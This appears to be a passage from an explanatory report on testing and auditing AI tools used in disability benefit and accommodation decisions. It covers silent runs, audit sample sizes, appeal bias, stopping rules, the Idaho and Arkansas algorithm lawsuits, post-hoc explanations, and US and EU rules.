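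For the test on past cases, independent assessors establish what each file contains, and staff compare the tool's summaries with the assessors' findings. This provides part of the validity evidence described earlier without putting any claimant at risk. The files should include faded scans, handwritten notes and long gaps in treatment, because these occur in real claims.

In silent mode, the tool processes live cases but the people deciding them don't see its output. In the slides that accompany Kawamoto's, Vincent Liu describes how Kaiser Permanente used silent mode to test a model that warns staff when patients on ordinary hospital wards are at risk. Between 3 and 4 per cent of these patients unexpectedly deteriorate or die. On old records, the model could detect rising risk up to 12 hours ahead. The silent run exposed problems with the live data, which staff fixed before choosing the risk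 level that would trigger an alert. They also began calculating risk every hour instead of every six hours.

A silent run at SSA would similarly show how well the summary tool handles current scans and file formats. But Kaiser's staff soon learned which patients had got worse, whereas no later event shows whether a disability claim was decided correctly. SSA would therefore need assessors to read a sample of the files in full to check the summaries.

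A silent run cannot show how examiners will respond to the tool, so the next stage is a pilot. SSA could choose at random which claims come with a summary, then compare the decisions and the time they took with those for claims without one. Kaiser introduced its alerts at 19 more hospitals in stages, which allowed comparisons between hospitals that had them and hospitals still waiting. An analysis of more than 500,000 hospital stays found that the risk of dying within 30 days was 16 per cent lower with the alerts. That result is for the whole arrangement, including remote nurses who respond first to each alert, so a hospital that bought only the model could not expect the same benefit.

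### What an audit of 300 cases can show

After launch, the organisation should regularly have assessors thoroughly examine a random sample of cases. Suppose they check 300 and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the audit therefore rules out only error rates above roughly 1 per cent. SSA receives more than two million disability claims a year, so serious errors in 1 per cent of them would affect more than 20,000 people.

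| Serious errors found in 300 random cases | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

To get the first figure down to 0.1 per cent, assessors would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding an error.

An overall sample gives far weaker evidence about a small group. If 2 per cent of claimants have a rare condition, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if all six were assessed correctly, the error rate for people with that condition could still be 39 per cent. An agency worried about a group should take a separate, larger sample from it. It should do the same for refusals, because many of the cases in an overall sample will be awards.

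These calculations also assume that auditors notice every serious error. If they notice half, a clean audit of 300 cases rules out only rates above 2 per cent. SSA's existing quality reviews have a related weakness. The National Academy of Social Insurance points out that reviewers work from the file the examiner assembled, so they may approve a decision that is reasonable on that file even though the examiner never requested the most important records. Auditors should contact the claimants in at least part of the sample and ask what is missing from their files.

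Auditing 300 cases at two hours each takes 600 hours, or about four months of one assessor's time. An agency that decides thousands of claims a month can spare that time.

### Why appeals are a biased sample

Appeal results, which agencies already have, are a poor substitute for an audit because people choose whether to appeal, and that choice depends a lot on how much help they have.

Suppose a tool refuses 1,000 claimants who have a lawyer or an organised relative, and 1,000 who have neither. It is wrong about 100 people in each group. In the first group, 40 per cent of the wrongly refused appeal, as do 5 per cent of the rightly refused. In the second, the figures are 4 per cent and 0.5 per cent. If every appeal is decided correctly, the agency will count 40 errors in the first group and four in the second, although the tool made 100 in each. About 47 per cent of appeals will succeed in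 each group, far above the true error rate of 10 per cent.

Appeals do not reveal wrongful awards, because nobody appeals against them. They also arrive late, and a claimant may win because of new evidence or worsening health. The National Academy of Social Insurance estimates that SSA eventually allows 48 per cent of claims in which the claimant appeals against a first-stage refusal. That figure is a good reason to investigate first-stage decisions, but it does not measure how many of them are wrong.

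### Changes that call for new tests

| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier installs a new language model | All the past cases, followed by another silent run |
| Prompt | Someone tells the model to keep summaries to one page | Omissions, especially about functional capacity |
| Input records | A hospital switches to a different AI scribe | Recent files from that hospital |
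| Claimant population | A new policy brings in people with different conditions | Error rates for the new claimants |
| Legal standard | A court broadens the meaning of a term | Cases the change affects, after assessors update the reference judgements |

The agency controls the prompt and can require suppliers by contract to give notice of a new model, but it may never hear about a change in the records. Liu reports that Kaiser's Northern California region has already switched between two suppliers of AI scribes. A disability examiner reading a patient's file would have no obvious way to know which product produced which notes.

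A new version of a model can make fewer errors overall and still harm some claimants. Suppose the old model got 20 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong, but 10 of those 15 are cases the old model got right. The agency should find out what those 10 have in common before it installs the new model.

An organisation should also repeat some tests every year, even if nothing seems to have changed. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that automation bias may be minor at first, while staff are still testing a tool, and grow as they get used to it. Planting known errors, as suggested earlier, would show whether examiners have stopped checking.

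Generative tools are harder to review, and Liu gives five reasons. Their output can vary when the input stays the same, their models change quickly, and the quality of an answer depends on the wording of the prompt and the context. There are also many unusual situations to test, and people may disagree about the right answer. The agency can't assume that a hosted language model that passed a test last year will still give the same results on the same cases, as a fixed formula would.

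Liu recommends several layers of monitoring, including staff training, a way to report problems from within the software, deliberate attempts to make the tool fail, and occasional independent audits by people and by language models. Staff will mostly report errors they notice, and omissions from a summary are hard to notice. Language models can check far more cases than people can, but in the *CliniCIRCA* tests described earlier, human reviewers rejected most of the errors that a model flagged. Models can help choose extra cases for auditors to read, but people should keep reviewing the random sample until an agency has shown that its automated checker finds the same serious errors they do.

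### Labels for AI-assisted records

Provenance is a record of who or what produced a piece of evidence and who edited it. Liu proposes three levels of provenance labelling for AI-assisted health records, on the principle that labels should be "pragmatic, not burdensome". Labels on low-risk records would show only that AI had helped. Labels on moderate-risk records would give details of the tool, and those on high-risk records would also show how a person had reviewed and edited the text. The proposal comes from a set of slides, and Liu does not say that Kaiser or anyone else has adopted it.

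The clinic may not know the risk when it writes the note. A neurologist's remark about walking to the shops is unimportant for choosing a drug, but two years later it may be the main evidence in the warehouse worker's benefit claim. Clinics could solve this problem by storing every note's full history and displaying only a short label until someone needs more.

The tool's name and version would be especially useful. If an AI scribe turned out to drop the second half of certain statements, an agency could find every note from that version and ask the affected claimants about possible omissions. An editing history is weaker evidence, since a doctor who changed nothing may have checked carefully and found nothing wrong. As with AI-text detection, a label should prompt an examiner to ask questions and not count against the claimant.

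### When to suspend a tool

An organisation needs a stopping rule that it can apply without a long argument. For example, it could audit 300 random cases and suspend the tool if six or more contain a serious error. A tool with a true serious-error rate of 1 per cent would fail that audit about 8 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 3 per cent about 89 per cent of the time. A stricter rule would catch more bad tools but would also stop more good ones.

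Some faults justify suspending a tool after one case. The coding mistake in Arkansas that mishandled cerebral palsy, described earlier, would have affected everyone in a similar situation, so there was no reason to wait for more cases. The agency could have stopped using the software for people with that diagnosis while it checked the rest of the software.

Suspending a tool works only if people can still assess claims without it. An agency that dismisses its experienced assessors when it adopts the software may be unable to switch it off. A partial suspension is often easier. SSA could keep using a tool to speed up awards while sending every proposed refusal to an examiner who reads the file without using the tool.

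### Notice, reasons and appeal in Idaho

The class action *K.W. v. Armstrong* shows what can happen when an agency neglects these stages. In Idaho, about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities received support at home through Medicaid. An assessor ticked boxes about each person's needs, and software converted the answers into an annual budget. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments. People sued after the state cut their budgets in 2011.

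The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the agency built the tool. The agency started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733, about a fifth. One discarded record showed a budget of $24 million. The remaining data under-represented one region of the state. Agency staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little money, or 360 to 540 people. The agency replied that the average person spent less than their budget, but the court answered that this average did not rule out shortfalls for particular people.

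The agency knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. It had never checked how many budgets were too small. A manager testified that lawyers had advised against testing or improving the tool during the lawsuit. That advice may have made sense in court, because a bad result would become evidence, but it left people on budgets that nobody was checking. Before the agency abolished human reconsideration, staff raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets were probably more likely to ask for reconsideration, so the staff estimates are a better guide to the overall error rate.

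The court held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes something away. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about Social Security disability benefits, US courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government.

The agency had sent people a notice with copies of the assessment and the calculation. The courts found this inadequate because people could see the new figure but not why it had fallen from the previous year. A later draft let the assessor tick a box to say that they had "observed or verified" a change. The court rejected this too, because an assessor who had relied on somebody else's comments might tick the box without naming that person. If the comments came from a former carer, for example, the person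 receiving the notice wouldn't know to explain that the carer was mistaken.

Appealing was just as hard. An official could raise a budget only for "health and safety" reasons, which no rule defined, and did not have to explain a refusal. Claimants could look at the booklet the assessor had used to score their abilities, but they couldn't copy it or use it at the hearing, because its publisher wanted it kept confidential. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, and a service coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help.

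The court ordered the agency to define the standard, let claimants use the relevant parts of the booklet, and improve and regularly test the tool. Before confirming a reduction, the agency also had to make sure that a competent person had agreed to help the claimant. Providing this help costs money, but without it, claimants who can't read the letter can make little use of their right to appeal.

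### Nine years later

The agency agreed in a settlement to replace the tool. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the agency missed a June 2022 deadline and still had no replacement in March 2025, when the court held it in contempt. Other agencies could plan for two of the obstacles.

The first was the cost of running two systems. Federal officials wanted Idaho to use the old and new tools side by side for a time. Silent running costs little when a tool reads existing files, but here each person would have had to go through two assessments. The agency decided on its own to wait. The judge saw merit in its wish to avoid running both, but held that it should have looked for extra money or asked the court for more time.

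The other was that the publisher of the new assessment refused to let claimants see its user's manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the claimants, a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with the state, which had to restart its selection of a tool. A working group that included the claimants' lawyers had compared three tools beforehand, but apparently nobody had asked whether claimants could see the manual. An agency should get a written answer to that question before it signs a contract.

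The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that, in the meantime, people keep the highest budget they have received since July 2011. This protects them from cuts by the faulty tool, but an old budget may be too small for someone whose needs have grown. The ACLU of Idaho's case page *K.W. v. Armstrong*, updated in November 2025, reports that the state still had no fair new system.

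### A narrower ruling in Arkansas

*Ledgerwood*, the lawsuit over Arkansas's home-care algorithm, concerned a different kind of notice. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that it would set hours of care with an objective tool. Claimants alleged that their hours fell by an average of 43 per cent after the algorithm replaced nurses' assessments, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In 2017 the state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour.

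On 14 May 2018, a judge barred the algorithm because the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rule that authorised it, according to Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The judge did not decide whether the hours of care were right. The department got an emergency rule approved within the week, and was ordered to stop a second time, according to Arkansas Online's *Judge* (2018). The state Supreme Court later overturned a finding of contempt, though a dissent accused the department of circumventing the first order, according to Arkansas Online.

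In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Womack, 2019), the court dismissed the department's appeal in April 2019 because there was nothing left to decide. The department had adopted a new rule, and the lower court had lifted its ban.

Public notice gives people a chance to object to a method before it affects them, and outside experts might have found the cerebral palsy mistake at that stage. But an agency can meet the notice requirement even if the method it publishes is bad. The court in the Idaho case went further and looked at how well the tool worked and what each person needed to challenge a result.

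### Reasons written to fit a score

Organisations can easily use generative AI to send every claimant a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the decision was reached. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, consider a hypothetical system that scores claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. The scoring may be too complex to explain, so an agency might ask a language model to write reasons that look like those in earlier decisions.

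Suppose such a system gives the warehouse worker a low score mainly because the clinic's notes are short. The language model then generates an explanation that the worker walks to local shops and had no new lesions on the latest scan. Both facts may be true, but neither produced the score. The worker could spend months gathering evidence about walking without changing what lowered the score.

An agency can test whether a tool's explanation gives the real grounds for a decision by changing the facts that the explanation cites. If the agency deletes a cited sentence from the notes, such as one about shopping, and the score stays the same, that sentence was probably not a ground for the decision. If the agency doubles the length of the notes without adding any facts and the score rises, the tool is treating length as a ground, which no official could defend.

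Pasquale and Malgieri also argue that language models cannot reason about a case because they only predict the next word, which is a weak argument now that models solve hard reasoning problems. Their objection to explanations written after the result doesn't depend on this argument, because even an excellent writer told to justify someone else's result is not reporting how that person reached it.

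People also invent reasons for decisions they have already made. But when an official gives a reason for refusing a claim, an appeal body can examine it and overturn the refusal if the reason is bad. An agency that uses a language model should likewise reconsider the claim if the stated reason is bad, rather than generate another reason for the same score.

Unlike this hypothetical system, SSA's project to draft rationales for disability decisions is supposed to leave the decision to an adjudicator, so the risk is subtler. Pasquale and Malgieri point out that writing an opinion can make a judge see that a first impression was wrong, and that software which drafts support for the first impression takes away that chance. SSA could ask adjudicators to write down the decisive evidence and their answer to the strongest contrary evidence before the software drafts anything.

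The EU Court of Justice ruled on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

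The right applies to automated decisions covered by the General Data Protection Regulation, which can include a score that somebody else relies on heavily, as the *SCHUFA* ruling established. For a support budget, the ruling might require an agency to tell a claimant that a record of daily help with washing, instead of weekly help, would have added six hours a week. A claimant who needs daily help would then know what evidence to send. The word "actually" also rules out an invented explanation, however clear.

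### What organisations do now

In 2025, the National Academy of Social Insurance recommended five guardrails for SSA: oversight from inside and outside the agency, tools that outsiders can understand and test, stronger purchasing rules, continuous monitoring, and protection of personal data. The Academy also suggested that SSA use any saved staff time for claims with little medical evidence, where software is least able to help. SSA doesn't have to follow these recommendations. They also don't include an error rate at which SSA should stop using a tool, so SSA would have to set one.

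The US Labor Department is reviewing ways to use AI to handle its own employees' requests for disability accommodations, such as a special chair or permission to work from home. An internal memo described in Government Executive's *Labor looks to AI to tackle accommodation requests from disabled employees* lists four possible uses: sorting requests by complexity and the quality of their documents, flagging incomplete or inconsistent medical evidence, sending updates and follow-up questions, and assessing whether an accommodation would work or suggesting alternatives. The memo says that staff will continue to make the decisions. None of these uses was operating when the article appeared.

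Sorting requests can decide who waits, even though the first three uses sound administrative. Jodi Hershey, who used to handle such requests at another federal agency, fears that people with little documentation will go to the back of the queue. Those employees often have the worst access to health care. The memo doesn't specify which requests would go first, so the department could avoid the problem by sending files with little documentation to its most experienced staff. The fourth use comes very close to the decision, and Hershey says the reviewer would be checking the algorithm's work.

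The department would also have trouble testing such a tool on past cases. One employee reported a surge in requests after the government ordered staff back to the office, so older requests may be quite different from current ones. Heckman (2026), in *Disability accommodations at Labor get extra scrutiny with annual reviews*, reports a further plan to review existing accommodations and possibly ask for updated medical documents. For permanent conditions, these reviews could add a lot of paperwork to an existing backlog and produce little new information.

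The evidence about Britain is weaker. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays contractors to assess people who claim disability benefits, and it checks a sample of their reports. Reports in the two lowest of four grades now need correction before anyone decides the claim. Disability News Service's *Leaked DWP ‘corner-cutting’ plans reveal changes to checks on assessments* (2026) relies on an unnamed member of DWP's assessment team, who says a red, amber and green system will replace the grades and only red reports will need correction. Some reports with significant errors would be amber, so they would not need correction. The source says the change will begin in January if DWP approves it. DWP has confirmed only that it is reviewing how it checks assessments.

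The reported change concerns assessments by people, but the same could happen in a software audit. If amber counts as acceptable, the failure rate will fall even if the reports are no better. An organisation that changes its grading should grade the same sample under both systems for a while, so that it can tell whether the reports have improved or the standard has dropped.

Exam boards mostly regulate the evidence they receive. NCBE, which runs the US legal ethics exam for future lawyers, sets out its requirements in *Guidelines for Medical Documentation*. A candidate with ADHD needs a signed report from a qualified professional, normally based on an evaluation within the past five years. The report should describe the candidate's current limitations, draw on evidence from other people, and give a reason for each accommodation. The guidelines don't mention AI. A signature shows who takes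 responsibility for the report, but not whether software generated the recommendations. NCBE could ask the professional to disclose this, and to confirm that they examined the candidate and can explain each recommendation.

### Duties in the United States and the European Union

The main policy for US federal agencies is OMB's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, which can include access to government benefits. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide human oversight. People affected should have a way to seek human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons.

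How the policy applies to a tool depends largely on the words "principal basis". An agency might argue that a tool which only sorts a queue or summarises a file is not the basis for any decision, but that argument is weak if examiners read the summary instead of the file. The policy applies only to federal agencies, so private insurers and employers are subject to other laws.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit eligibility and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated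 products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act will leave gaps even then. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a fixed formula like the one in Arkansas could fall outside it. Pasquale and Malgieri argue that the benefits category would cover a scoring system but not a separate language model that writes explanations for the scores. Data protection law applies in both cases if the decision is automated, so European agencies already have duties to explain such decisions.

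### The cost of waiting

Review takes time, and much of the harm from delay falls on disabled people. Some Labor Department employees have waited a year or more for a decision. First claims pending at SSA rose from 523,000 in 2017 to 1.2 million in July 2024, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance. If a tool is good, claimants wait longer than they need to while an organisation tests it without using its output in decisions.

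Suppose a tool cuts the wait for a decision by 20 days but wrongly refuses one extra eligible person in every 100 claims. If 35 of the 100 claimants are eligible, they spend a total of about 700 fewer days without payment. If the wrongly refused person wins an appeal after 400 days, the tool still reduces the total days without payment. But suppose one in five wrongly refused people never appeals and loses ten years of benefit. The average loss per wrongly refused person is then 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 3,650, or about 1,050 days, so the tool does more harm than good because this exceeds the 700 days saved.

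Even this comparison favours the tool too much, because it lets short waits for many people offset severe harm to one, much as a compensatory score does. But it does show which facts an agency needs. The result depends heavily on how many wrongly refused people never appeal, which the agency can estimate only by auditing refusals.

The amount of review should depend on what happens if the tool is wrong. A tool that reminds staff to answer an email needs a short test. One that prioritises urgent claims needs audits of the claims it ranks lower. A tool that can lead to a refusal should go through every stage of review, and the agency should hire enough staff to keep claims moving while that happens.

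Organisations can also make the wait less harmful by offering interim accommodations. Heckman (2026), in *Labor’s disability accommodation delays under scrutiny by House lawmakers*, reports that lawmakers complained the Labor Department seldom considers them. One employee there waited months for an ergonomic chair after the department had approved his request. A department could lend someone a chair on the day they ask, and take it back if it later refuses the request.
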